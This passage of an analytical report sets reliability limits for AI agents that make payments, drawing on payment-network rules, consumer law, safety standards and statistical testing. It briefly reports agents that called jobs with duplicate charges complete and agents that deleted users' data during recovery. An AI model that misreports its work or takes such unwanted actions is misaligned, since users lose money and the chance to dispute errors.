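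A rate of 1 in 1,000, graded excellent for automated processing, exceeds the limit of 1 in 1,475 for refundable $200 charges. Kansas City's rate of 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500, would meet that limit but would be eight times the limit for unrecoverable charges.

Comparing losses is fairer than comparing rates, because the city's payments are much larger. The $185,000 it had not yet recovered is about 1.5 cents for every $200 it paid, close to the one cent assumed for *B* in the $200 cases. If a user accepted the same proportional loss on a $20,000 transfer, *B* would be about $1.50 and the limit would be 1 in 11,000. Human performance therefore supports the limits for $200 charges but not the limit of 1 in 1.6 million for transfers.

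The main reason to hold agents to the stricter figure is that they can fail together. A software fault can affect thousands of agents within minutes, whereas clerks make many of their mistakes separately. Richmond City Auditor (2026) lists causes such as invoices submitted more than once, small variations in invoice numbers and duplicate supplier records, and Kansas City's auditor also mentions typing errors and staff who override controls. A company with an automatic stop and reserves to cover the losses could reasonably choose a limit nearer to 1 in 11,000, but a person who would lose most of her savings has good reason to want the stricter one.

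Agents that process invoices could also make the same mistakes as the clerks. Two submissions of the same bill with slightly different numbers look like two separate payments, and giving each its own idempotency key won't prevent the second payment. About a quarter of the duplicates in Richmond's latest review had no purchase order, a record of what the city had agreed to buy. Requiring an agent to match each payment to a purchase order would help with this kind of duplicate.

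Placing no limit on repeated page reads is also open to challenge, because reading isn't always harmless. Opening a seat map may hold a seat for ten minutes, so an agent that reloads it several times could make a flight look full. Under the formula, a company report that costs $5 per download has a limit of 1 in 500. The limit should depend on what the page does, even if the agent only means to obtain information.

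Disclosure is harder to fit into the formula. If an agent enters the traveller's passport number on an untrustworthy site to see a price, nearly all the harm occurs the first time. A limit on repeats wouldn't help her, so the agent needs permission before it enters the number.

### Limits for each kind of action

The table applies the formula to the other three errors a target has to limit. Each cell gives the highest permitted rate and then the assumed cost of one error. The rate is one cent divided by that cost, except for page reads, where the result is above one, and unresolved transfers. For those transfers *B* is ten cents, because a phone call to the bank costs much less than sending $20,000 twice.

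| Action | Duplicates | Omissions | Unresolved cases | False completion reports | Mechanism required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page read with no side effects | No limit ($0.001) | 1 in 10 ($0.10) | 1 in 10 ($0.10) | 1 in 100 ($1) | A cap on reloads |
| Reversible write, such as saving a draft | 1 in 10 ($0.10) | 1 in 100 ($1) | 1 in 50 ($0.50) | 1 in 100 ($1) | A check before repeating |
| $200 charge, usually refundable | 1 in 1,500 ($14.75) | 1 in 2,000 ($20) | 1 in 300 ($3) | 1 in 20,000 ($200) | A key or uniqueness rule, or else a delayed check before any retry; a later look at the bank record |
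| $200 charge, unrecoverable | 1 in 20,000 ($200) | 1 in 2,000 ($20) | 1 in 300 ($3) | 1 in 20,000 ($200) | A key or uniqueness rule, or else approval for every attempt |
| Refundable $200 fee with a deadline | 1 in 1,500 ($14.75) | 1 in 200,000 ($2,000) | 1 in 100,000 at the deadline ($1,000) | 1 in 200,000 ($2,000) | An early first attempt, a key, and a person who can step in |
| $20,000 transfer, rarely recoverable | 1 in 1.6 million ($16,010) | 1 in 10,000 ($100) | 1 in 100 ($10) | 1 in 2 million ($20,000) | A key set by the harness, approval, comparison with bank records, and an automatic stop |

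For the payments, the cost of a false report is the largest loss it could hide. The figure for unresolved cases at the deadline assumes that half of them turn out to be unpaid. Anyone with better estimates can replace the costs and recalculate the limits.

These limits are derived from assumed costs and are not official figures from NIST (the US standards institute), a payment network or another standards body. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* recommends that organisations set minimum thresholds for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real use, but leaves the level to them. It also argues for stricter requirements when an agent acts without human review. In the formula, removing the reviewer lowers *r*, which tightens the limit.

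The false-completion limits would be hard for current agents to meet. If an agent duplicated exactly 1 refundable charge in 1,475 and, like LIMBO's agents, reported 90% of the jobs with duplicates as complete, its false-completion rate would be about twelve times the limit of 1 in 20,000.

The last column matters because whether a retry can cause harm depends on the service. When Sah and colleagues tested automatic retries after a lost acknowledgement, duplicates occurred in 60% of trials in one payment job, 35% in another and none in a database job with a uniqueness rule.

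A small pilot by Trofimov and Novikov, with 17 failed programs and one model, supports having the harness set the key. Asking the model to label each operation with an identifier didn't detectably reduce harm, and the model often gave a repeated operation a new identifier. A key derived from the contents of a call can match writes that the task requires. The strictest version of such a key would have matched every harmful write in 14 of 30 harmful recoveries, but in 30 cases across the wider sample it would also have matched required writes, such as adding a product to the cart again after the agent had emptied it.

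A limit on duplicates also leaves out other damage that agents do while recovering from an error. Trofimov and Novikov confirmed 143 partly completed programs whose outcomes they could judge, and 30 of these led to a harmful recovery. Weighted to represent their full collection, the rate is 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). Twenty of the 30 involved duplicates. In four, the agent deleted something it should have kept, such as the contents of an existing shopping cart, and in six it made a new but wrong change, such as ordering the wrong product. Most of the agents used old or small models, so newer ones may do better. A rule that flagged repeated calls caught 75% of the duplicates in the wider sample but only 41% of all the harm. Wrong purchases and deletions therefore need their own limits, which can be calculated with the same formula.

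For the rarest errors, counting duplicates is not enough, because an agent can retry recklessly for months before causing one. For the $20,000 transfer, a target could instead count every retry that is unjustified under the rule Liu and colleagues used.

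## What payment rules and safety standards already tolerate

Payment networks and safety engineers set limits on error long before AI agents existed. In the United States, a company that collects money from bank accounts can have up to 1 in 200 debits returned as unauthorised before it breaches a limit. Aviation guidance allows a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system about once in a billion flight hours. The aviation limit is stricter largely because a crash can't be reversed the way a bank debit can.

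### Bank debits

Nacha writes the rules for the ACH network, which US companies use to pay wages and collect bills. In an ACH debit, a company such as a gym asks its bank to collect money from a customer's account at another bank. The customer's bank can return the debit if, for example, the customer never agreed to it. Nacha's *ACH Network Risk and Enforcement Topics* sets levels for three return rates.

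| Reason for return | Level | Network average, 2013 | What happens above the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer did not authorise it | 0.5% | 0.03% | The company's bank must get the rate down |
| Wrong account details | 3% | 0.33% | Nacha may open an inquiry |
| Any reason, including lack of funds | 15% | 1.42% | Nacha may open an inquiry |

The company's bank measures each rate over 60 days or two calendar months. In an example from Nacha (2025), 500 unauthorised returns from 100,000 debits give a rate of 0.5%. The count of unauthorised returns now includes debits that the customer authorised but that broke the terms she agreed to. A second $200 debit could therefore count if she had agreed to only one and her bank returned it under the code for such debits.

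The 0.5% limit is much looser than the limit of 1 in 1,475 derived earlier for refundable $200 charges. But Nacha set it at more than 16 times the network average to find the worst companies, and considers a rate of 0.5% a sign of bad practice. The average of 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300, better describes what the network normally achieves. Neither figure is a duplicate rate, because both include fraud and omit duplicates that nobody noticed.

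Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement* permits a company to reverse a payment for only a few reasons, one of which is that it collected the payment twice. The reversal has to reach the customer's bank within five banking days of the original settlement, carry the label "REVERSAL" and show the same amount and company identifier as the original. A company can't reverse a payment because it changed its mind, and the customer's bank can return an improper reversal.

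When a company resubmits a returned debit, its bank must mark the new one "RETRY PYMT" and keep the company name, identifier and amount unchanged, so the customer can see that it relates to an earlier debit. This works because the company knows from the return that the first attempt failed, whereas an agent doesn't know that after a timeout.

The company's bank also owes the customer's bank a fee for each debit returned as unauthorised, under a rule described in the Federal Register (2017). Nacha's *Risk and Quality Rules Fact Sheet* (2019) cites a cost study that supported a fee of $3.50 to $5.50. The company does not pay the fee directly, but Nacha expected the fee to make banks watch high-risk companies more closely.

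Monitoring may have reduced errors. The Atlanta Fed's *Is It the Right Time for Lower ACH Return Rate Thresholds* (2013) reports that the unauthorised return rate fell from 0.06% in 2005 to 0.03% in 2012, and attributes the fall to several measures, including a 1% limit introduced in 2008. Because the period starts three years before that limit, these figures can't show how much the limit contributed.

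Under a separate Nacha rule for large incidents, a wilful or reckless violation is egregious if it involves at least 500 payments, or several payments worth at least $500,000 in total. The most serious class carries a penalty of up to $500,000 per occurrence and can lead to the company's suspension. EPCOR's *Nacha Fines Explained* (2026) adds that such cases skip the usual warnings. A company whose agents suddenly duplicated thousands of debits could stay below 0.5% over two months and still fall under this rule if Nacha's panel judged the violation reckless.

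These return-rate limits cover only debits, so if an agent sends $20,000 to a supplier twice, the second payment doesn't count towards them. The sender can request a reversal within the five days, but the money has to come out of the supplier's account, which may be empty.

### Card disputes

For purchases where the buyer doesn't present a physical card, Visa (2025) measures sellers by the total number of fraud reports and disputes divided by the number of settled transactions. An acquirer, the bank or processor that handles a seller's card payments, is "above standard" at a ratio of 0.5% and "excessive" at 0.7%. The limit for a single seller in the US, Canada, the EU and the Asia-Pacific region fell from 2.2% to 1.5% on 1 April 2026. Anyone over a limit has to take steps to reduce the risk.

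The limit for shops in those regions applies only to those with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month. A shop with 1,000 on 10,000 sales is exempt, even though its ratio is 10%. Visa also excludes disputes that the shop settles early through certain services. A shop that double-charges customers and quickly refunds those who complain may therefore have a lower ratio than one that makes fewer mistakes but contests each one.

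Card networks can also penalize merchants for persistent excessive fraud. *Network Monitoring Programs*, a guide from the payment processor TabaPay, lists the monthly penalties. Merchants pay nothing in the first month and $500 in the second, and the penalty reaches $100,000 from the nineteenth.

### Getting the money back

*§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation E, gives US bank customers a fixed procedure for disputing errors in electronic transfers, including debit-card payments. Errors include unauthorised and incorrect transfers. A second charge for a single purchase would normally count as an incorrect transfer.

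Suppose a hotel takes one booking and charges the traveller's debit card twice.

1. She tells her bank within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that first shows the error.
2. The bank investigates within 10 business days. If it needs longer, it normally has to credit the disputed $200 to her account while it continues.
3. It then has up to 45 days from her notice, or 90 for some transactions, such as those from outside the country.
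4. If it finds an error, it corrects her account within one business day.

The bank also has to refund any fees it charged because of the error, according to CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors*. That would cover an overdraft fee, but not a landlord's fee for late rent. Asking whether a payment has left the account, without claiming an error, doesn't start the procedure, so an agent that only checks an uncertain payment with the bank has not yet reported an error.

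Credit cards come under Regulation Z. CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* also gives the customer 60 days to report an error, but requires written notice. The card company has to resolve the dispute within two billing cycles and no more than 90 days. Until then the customer doesn't have to pay the disputed amount, and the company can't report her as late for withholding it. For a duplicate charge, this is better for her than the debit-card procedure, because the $200 never leaves her bank account.

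Regulation Z also covers duplicate refunds. If the card company credits $100 and the shop later refunds the same $100, the card company can take back its credit, provided the customer doesn't incur fees as a result. Without this rule, an agent that requests a refund from both could leave the customer with twice what she was owed.

These rules partly support the idea that payment systems tolerate errors because they can correct them. Each system assigns someone to investigate, sets a deadline and makes somebody pay. But this process starts when a person notices a wrong charge and complains, and an agent that tells its user a duplicated purchase went well prevents that complaint. The published limits mostly identify businesses with unusually bad records, so they don't establish that 1 duplicate in 200 is harmless.

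### Failures per demand and per hour

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment, for example by shutting a valve when the pressure in a chemical tank gets too high. The standard defines four safety integrity levels, each with a permitted range for dangerous failures.

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
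|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The middle column is for protection that has to act no more than once a year, such as the emergency valve. It gives the average probability that the valve system fails when the pressure rises. The last column is for protection that acts more often or continuously, such as a control that keeps a machine below a dangerous speed. The values in the two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the 8,760 hours in a year.

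The level engineers choose depends partly on how severe an accident would be. Suppose the pressure in the tank would become dangerous once every 10 years, and an explosion would probably kill a worker. If the company decides to tolerate one such explosion in 20,000 years, the valve system may fail on at most 1 demand in 2,000, which requires level 3. If the explosion would only damage the tank, the company might tolerate one every 500 years. The system could then fail on 1 demand in 50, and level 1 would be enough. Under the standard, regulators and the people responsible for the equipment decide what frequency is tolerable.

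### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators publish limits on how often a failure may occur, depending on its severity. The table shows the approximate limits for large aircraft in guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), under rule 25.1309 of each agency's code.

| Effect of the failure | Highest average frequency per flight hour |
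|---|---|
| Major: a significant reduction in safety margins, possibly with injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

EASA's guidance explains where the last figure came from. Historically, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed all system failures together to cause at most one serious accident per 10 million flight hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, so each may occur at most once per billion flight hours. Regulators also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

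The same division is useful for agents. If a traveller's agent is allowed to duplicate 1 unrecoverable charge in 20,000, that allowance has to cover every cause, including late requests, redelivery and crashes. If it is split equally among five causes, each can account for 1 duplicate in 100,000 charges.

### Why the safety figures do not transfer

One obstacle to copying an hourly failure limit is that the error rate it allows per payment depends on how often the agent pays. Under a limit of one failure in 100 million hours, an agent that makes ten payments an hour may duplicate 1 payment in a billion. An agent that runs all month but makes a single payment may duplicate about 1 in 137,000, because each payment comes with 730 hours of running time. Yet a duplicate costs both users the same amount.

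Li's experiments measured how often agents duplicated a write after a fault, so failures per demand are a closer match. A lost acknowledgement, for example, is a demand, and the protection is whatever stops the agent from paying twice. Frontier models duplicated 0.5% of writes after a lost acknowledgement, which is within the range for level 2. The rate was 8% after a misleading server error, within the range for level 1, and 56% for late commits, which is worse than any level allows.

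That comparison doesn't mean a model could be certified. IEC 61508 applies its failure probabilities to random hardware faults, such as a worn relay. For software, it prescribes design, review and testing methods that become stricter at each level, because a programming error is present in every copy and causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. The same is true of a retry bug in a harness and of a model's tendency to treat an empty booking list as proof that nothing was booked. Aviation guidance takes a similar approach to software.

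Protective systems also often have a safe state. If a pressure sensor fails, the system can close the valve and stop production, which costs money but hurts nobody. An agent has no action that is safe for every task. Stopping after a timeout prevents a duplicate hotel booking, but it may make a student miss an exam. A limit copied from a shutdown system would not account for the harm done when an agent fails to act.

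A limit meant to prevent hundreds of deaths would be far too strict for a $200 charge that a hotel will refund. But the method for setting that limit also works for agents. It consists of deciding how bad each outcome is, choosing a tolerable frequency for it, and dividing that frequency among the possible causes.

### Duplicate, unauthorised and unwanted purchases

Remedies in payment law depend on why a charge is wrong, and an agent can make the reasons harder to tell apart. Each of the cases below could appear on a card statement as an extra $200.

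| What happened | How the law is likely to see it | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel charged twice for one booking | An error | Refund from the hotel, or a dispute through the bank |
| The agent made two bookings after a timeout | Unclear, possibly two valid purchases | Cancellation under the hotel's terms |
| A thief used the card | An unauthorised charge | Legal protection against unauthorised use |
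| The agent booked a room the traveller dislikes | An authorised but unwanted purchase | Cancellation or return |

The second case is the hardest. The traveller wanted one room, but the hotel received two valid orders and reserved two rooms. Regulation Z covers goods or services that the customer didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, including the wrong quantity. This helps a customer whose agent ordered one lamp and was sent two, but it may not help if the agent ordered two, because the shop delivered what its records show was ordered.

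She could instead argue that the second payment was unauthorised. For credit cards, that depends on whether whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which the CFPB leaves to state or other applicable law. For electronic transfers, Wolters Kluwer's *Billing Error Procedures* explains that if a customer gives someone the means to use her account, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. The rule was written about people, so it isn't obvious how it applies to software, but a bank could still argue that a traveller who gave an agent her card details had authorised its payments.

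Credit-card customers can also bring claims against the card company over a purchase, a right separate from the billing-error procedure (CFPB, 2020). But the traveller would first need a valid complaint against the hotel, and a hotel that honoured two bookings may have done nothing wrong.

### What shops and card companies promise

Some retailers' own terms say who is responsible for an agent's purchases. Thubron reports in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* that Target, a US retailer, changed its terms on 22 March 2026. If a customer lets Google's Gemini shop for her, the new terms treat its purchases as "transactions authorized by you". Target doesn't guarantee that the agent will do what she intends, but she can return products under Target's usual policy.

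The terms also require the customer to review the agent's activity and promptly report anything outside its permissions, according to Wilkins in *Target Warns That If Its AI Shopping Agent Makes an Expensive Mistake*. For a duplicated lamp, a return may be an adequate remedy, though it takes a trip to the shop. A return is much less useful for food that spoils before the customer notices the duplicate. The terms also don't clearly settle a case in which the agent orders once and Target's system charges twice, since the agent performed only one transaction. They can't cancel a bank's legal duty to investigate a reported error, although the bank may treat them as evidence that the customer authorised the purchase.

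American Express, by contrast, offers cardholders protection against mistakes by AI agents. For duplicate orders, this protection is most valuable if it covers the second case in the table, where both orders were valid. How much it covers depends on which agents qualify and on how customers show that the agent made a mistake and that they didn't just change their minds.

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which keeps evidence of the information each party saw. If a traveller says she asked for one room, a record of that instruction supports her account. But the protocol doesn't determine who pays for a purchase she didn't approve. ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* advises customers to keep their own records of instructions, spending limits and approvals.

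On 22 September 2026, a group of banks including NatWest, Bank of America, ING, ASB Bank and Capital One warned that agent shopping was developing faster than consumer protection. The group said customers don't know whether they will be protected or whom to contact if something goes wrong, according to *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. It also warned that agents may steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. For example, a traveller whose agent pays by bank transfer instead of credit card can't withhold payment while she disputes a duplicate.

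The group wants agents to disclose their involvement in a transaction. This would help identify duplicates, because banks could then compare how often different agents' purchases end in disputes. Banks have a financial interest in knowing this, since they handle the disputes and may bear some of the losses.

### The law on electronic mistakes

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can act without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, such programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it. A traveller therefore can't get out of a booking her agent made just because she never saw the page.

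Section 10 gives people a limited right to undo mistakes. Suppose the traveller herself types "11 rooms" instead of "1" on a hotel's automated website. She can avoid the order if the site gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error and she

- promptly tells the hotel about the mistake and that she didn't intend the order,
- takes reasonable steps to return anything she received, and
- hasn't used it or benefited from it.

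The hotel's terms can't take this right away, but the right covers a mistake that an individual makes when dealing with someone else's program. When the traveller's own agent books twice, her own software makes the mistake, and she would have to persuade a court that the mistake counts as hers. Many sites also show a page for reviewing the order, which may end the right even if the agent clicked through it in a second.

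Another part of section 10 might fit duplicates better. If two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. An agreed idempotency key could arguably be such a procedure. If the agent sent the same key twice and the hotel ignored it, the traveller would have a reason to reject the second booking. This reading is untested, and a hotel could reply that a second order isn't an error in the first. If neither rule applies, section 10 leaves the matter to the parties' contract and to other law, including the law of mistake.

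The United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts (2005) has a similar rule in Article 14. A person who makes an input error on another party's automated system, and gets no chance to correct it, can withdraw the affected part of the message. She must give notice as soon as possible and must not have gained any material benefit. The convention excludes purchases for personal or household use, so it could protect an employee booking rooms for a company but not a tourist. Like section 10, it was written for cases where a human makes the mistake and a machine receives it.

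### Who has a reason to prevent duplicates

A developer that bears none of the loss has little financial reason to meet a strict target. Suppose its agents make a million refundable $200 charges a month and duplicate 1 in 500. At the average cost of $14.75 per duplicate used earlier, customers lose $29,500 a month. Better key handling would cost the developer $10,000 a month and reduce duplicates to 1 in 1,475, saving customers about $19,500. The change is worth making overall, but the developer would get nothing back. Even if it had to cover half of its customers' losses, it would save only $9,750, which is less than the change costs.

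Reputation and the risk of losing access to shops both provide some pressure. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) points out that retailers decide whether an agent can shop with them. A retailer could exclude an agent that keeps generating refunds. Both pressures work only if somebody traces the duplicate to the agent.

If the developer had to pay for every duplicate, a hotel would have no reason to change how it handles bookings. Yet a hotel that refuses idempotency keys, or runs a payment half an hour after the page timed out, can often prevent the second booking more cheaply than the developer can. In Li's experiments, when a query couldn't resolve the fault, the service's guarantees mattered far more than the choice of model.

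A compromise could follow the model of Nacha's fee, which charges a party that can influence the source of the error. For agents, the developer could pay when its harness retried without a key or changed the key between attempts, and the seller could pay when it received the same key twice and charged twice. The traveller would get her money back first, and the companies would then settle the cost between them. This would work only if both companies recorded each request, its time and its key.

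## Testing whether an agent meets its target

The simplest way to check that an agent stays within its limit on duplicates is to have it make many test payments and count how often it pays twice. For unrecoverable $200 charges, the limit derived earlier is 1 duplicate in 20,000 payments, and 1,000 test payments without a duplicate are almost no evidence that an agent meets it. An agent that duplicates 1 payment in 1,000, twenty times the limit, still has a 37% chance of getting that result.

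### The rule of three

Treat each write as one trial, and let *p* be the probability that the agent duplicates it. If the trials are independent, the probability of no duplicates in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, apply the same model to software that controls aircraft and reactors. A clean record makes a rate implausible if an agent with that rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing the record. The boundary is where

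(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound after *n* clean trials, which statisticians call the rule of three. To support a limit of 1 in 20,000, an agent needs 60,000 clean trials.

An agent that is better than the limit can still fail this test. If it duplicates 1 payment in 40,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 60,000 payments without a duplicate. At one-tenth of the limit, it has a 74% chance. A tester can fail fewer of these agents by deciding in advance to accept one duplicate, but the test then needs about 95,000 payments. Restarting the test after each duplicate until the agent passes is not valid, because an agent exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt and a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

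### What injected faults save

Most of those 60,000 payments would meet no fault, so they would reveal little about how the agent handles one. Testers can save time by causing the faults deliberately. Let *f* be the share of writes that meet an ambiguous fault in real use, *d* the share of those that the agent duplicates, and *d*₀ the share it duplicates when nothing goes wrong. Then

field duplicate rate = *f* × *d* + (1 − *f*) × *d*₀.

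If *f* is 1 in 1,000 and *d*₀ is zero, a field limit of 1 in 20,000 becomes a limit of 5% on faulted writes, because (1/20,000) ÷ (1/1,000) = 1/20. By the rule of three, 60 clean faulted trials can support that limit. The value of *f* here is an assumption that each company should replace with its own measurement.

| Action | Field limit | Clean trials without injected faults | Limit on faulted writes | Clean trials with injected faults |
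|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 charge, usually refundable | 1 in 1,475 | 4,400 | 68% | 5 |
| $200 charge, unrecoverable | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | 5% | 60 |
| $20,000 transfer | 1 in 1.6 million | 4.8 million | 0.06% | 4,800 |

Engineers call this accelerated testing. Butler and Finelli calculate that, for a system that handles one input a month, 16 days of testing could demonstrate a failure probability of one in a billion per ten hours, if each test took a tenth of a second. They add that this is rarely possible for real-time control systems, since a flight computer handles ten or more inputs every second. An agent that buys something a few times a week is closer to the once-a-month system, although a trial with a language model takes much longer than a tenth of a second.

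The same conversion estimates field rates from published test results. Frontier models duplicated 56% of the writes that took effect late. If 1 write in 1,000 takes effect late and nothing else goes wrong, the field rate of duplicates is 5.6 in 10,000. That is just under the limit of 6.8 in 10,000 for a refundable $200 charge, but eleven times the limit for an unrecoverable one.

An uncertain test result can still be enough for a decision. GPT-6 Astra's late-commit rate was 25%, with a 95% interval from 13% to 42%. On the same assumption, its field rate would be between 1.3 and 4.2 in 10,000. That whole range is below the limit for refundable charges and above the limit for unrecoverable ones.

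### Measuring how often faults happen

The estimates above depend as much on *f* as on the agent. If 1 write in 500 took effect late, the field rate would double to 11.2 in 10,000 and exceed both limits. A harness can count timeouts and server errors in its own logs, but it receives a normal success message after a redelivery, so the service has to supply the number of redeliveries. The service's records are also needed to identify which timed-out payments went through.

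A company that finds 100 ambiguous faults in 100,000 writes can estimate *f* at 1 in 1,000, with a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.2 in 1,000 if the faults are independent. At the upper end, the limit for unrecoverable charges on faulted writes tightens from 5% to 4.2%, which raises the required number of clean trials from 60 to 72. Faults cluster in outages, so the uncertainty is larger than this interval suggests, and an estimate from a month without a major outage may be too low.

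The mix of faults matters too. The next table combines Li's rates for frontier models with an invented mix.

| Fault | Assumed faults per million writes | Duplicate rate | Duplicates per million writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 500 | 0.5% | 2.5 |
| Misleading server error | 300 | 8% | 24 |
| Late commit | 150 | 56% | 84 |
| Redelivery | 50 | 74% | 37 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 147.5 |

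Late commits make up 15% of these faults and cause 57% of the duplicates. The total duplicate rate is about 1 in 6,800 writes, which meets the limit for refundable charges but is three times the limit for unrecoverable ones. Testing equal numbers of each fault without weighting the results would more than double the estimate, to 346 duplicates per million writes. Testers can still run equal numbers to get enough trials of each fault, if they then weight the results by how often each fault occurs in use.

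Injected faults also provide no evidence about *d*₀, the rate of duplicates when no fault occurs. An agent might, for example, book a second hotel after losing track of the first. Li found no duplicates in runs without faults, but each model had only about two dozen such runs, and 24 runs without a duplicate give an upper bound of about 12% on the rate. For unrecoverable charges, a company that allows half its limit for duplicates without faults needs 120 trials with faults and 120,000 ordinary trials, all without a duplicate. For most companies, live payments are the only practical source of that many ordinary trials.

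### Why repeated runs count for less

The rule of three is valid only if trials are independent. Trials in a test suite rarely are, because the suite reuses a small number of jobs. If an agent mistakes one shop's "payment pending" page for a failure, it will probably do so every time, and a thousand runs on a different shop's page would never reveal the mistake. Li's data include 868 pairs of runs with the same model, job and fault. In 96% of those pairs, either both runs produced a duplicate or neither did.

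Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *n* is the number of runs, *m* is the average number of runs per job template, and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a template are. When *ρ* is 0, every run counts fully. When it is 1, each template counts once, however often the tester repeats it.

Suppose a tester runs 12 templates 250 times each, for 3,000 runs, and *ρ* is 0.1. The divisor is 1 + 249 × 0.1 = 25.9, so the runs count as about 116 independent runs. If none of them fails, the upper bound is 2.6%, where the uncorrected rule would give 0.1%. Repeating the same templates more times hardly helps, because with 12 templates and this value of *ρ* the effective size cannot exceed 120.

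Li used this correction. GPT-6 Astra produced no duplicates after lost acknowledgements, misleading server errors and interrupted batches, but its 95% interval still runs from 0 to 9%. Although each model had about 212 runs with these faults, the interval is as wide as it would be with roughly 40 independent runs.

An unrecoverable charge requires 60 effective trials, which a tester can get by running 12 templates nine times each, since 108/1.8 = 60. Running 60 templates once each would give the same effective number with fewer runs and cover more kinds of page. Testers can't estimate *ρ* from a test that produced no duplicates, because every result is the same, so they have to use a cautious value based on an earlier test that did produce some.

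### The limits of testing

Directly testing the agent on the $20,000 transfer is impractical. A company that makes 100 transfers a day would need about 130 years to collect 4.8 million error-free ones. It could simulate them faster, but with *ρ* at 0.1 it would need at least 480,000 different job templates.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about aircraft software in 1993. They calculated that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for about 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear. They also considered models that predict reliability from how quickly programmers find and fix bugs. In six test programs, finding the last bug that needed fixing would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

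Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain the difficulty in terms of what an observer can reasonably believe. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for a time *t*₀ without failure should give it a probability of

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

of running for a further time *t* without failure. When *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half. Applied to payments, 60,000 clean trials justify only an even chance that the next 60,000 will also be clean. To be 95% confident about the next 60,000, the observer would need more than a million.

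A good track record with earlier versions is limited evidence that a new release will meet its target. Another formula in the same paper gives the probability that a developer's next product will meet its target as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) if the last *n* products all did, again starting from no opinion. After five successful releases of an agent, that is 6/7, or 86%. The formula assumes that the new release resembles the old ones, which is doubtful when a developer replaces the underlying model.

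Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems showing that about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation. A developer testing one agent would almost certainly not see such a fault, but a company running 5,000 agents around the clock would encounter each one about once a year.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. Other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test software and the program that grades the results are correct. If the grader misses one duplicate in ten, running more tests will not reveal the error. They add that the highest reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available for it, although their first paper is commonly read as setting a fixed numerical limit.

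### What an enforced guarantee adds

An idempotency key that the service enforces changes what testers have to establish. Li saw no duplicates in 432 retries that reused the original key after a late commit. Statistically, this supports an upper bound of 0.7% on the duplicate rate at best. The proof that keys prevent duplicates is much stronger because, if its assumptions hold, it covers every possible delay.

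The tester then has to check those assumptions. Littlewood and Strigini recommend splitting a failure probability into two parts: the probability that an assumption is false, and the probability of failure if it is true. A cautious analyst can assume that the system always fails when the assumption is false. For the transfer, suppose 1 write in 1,000 encounters a fault, and the key is missing, changed, expired or ignored in at most 1 in 1,600 of those writes. The duplicate rate is then at most 1 in 1.6 million.

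Key handling is easier to test than a model's judgement because it is a small piece of ordinary software. A tester can crash it before and after every step and check whether it sends the same key when it restarts. The tests have to include these faults because keys are most likely to go missing during a crash, which is also when the harness is most likely to repeat a payment. A failure rate measured on days without faults would be misleading.

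A company can multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards only if the failures are independent. If the key fails once in 1,000 cases and the user misses a repeated request once in 1,000, independent failures would coincide once in a million cases. But if a crash erases the record of the first payment, both safeguards fail for the same reason, because the harness creates a new key and shows the user what looks like a first request.

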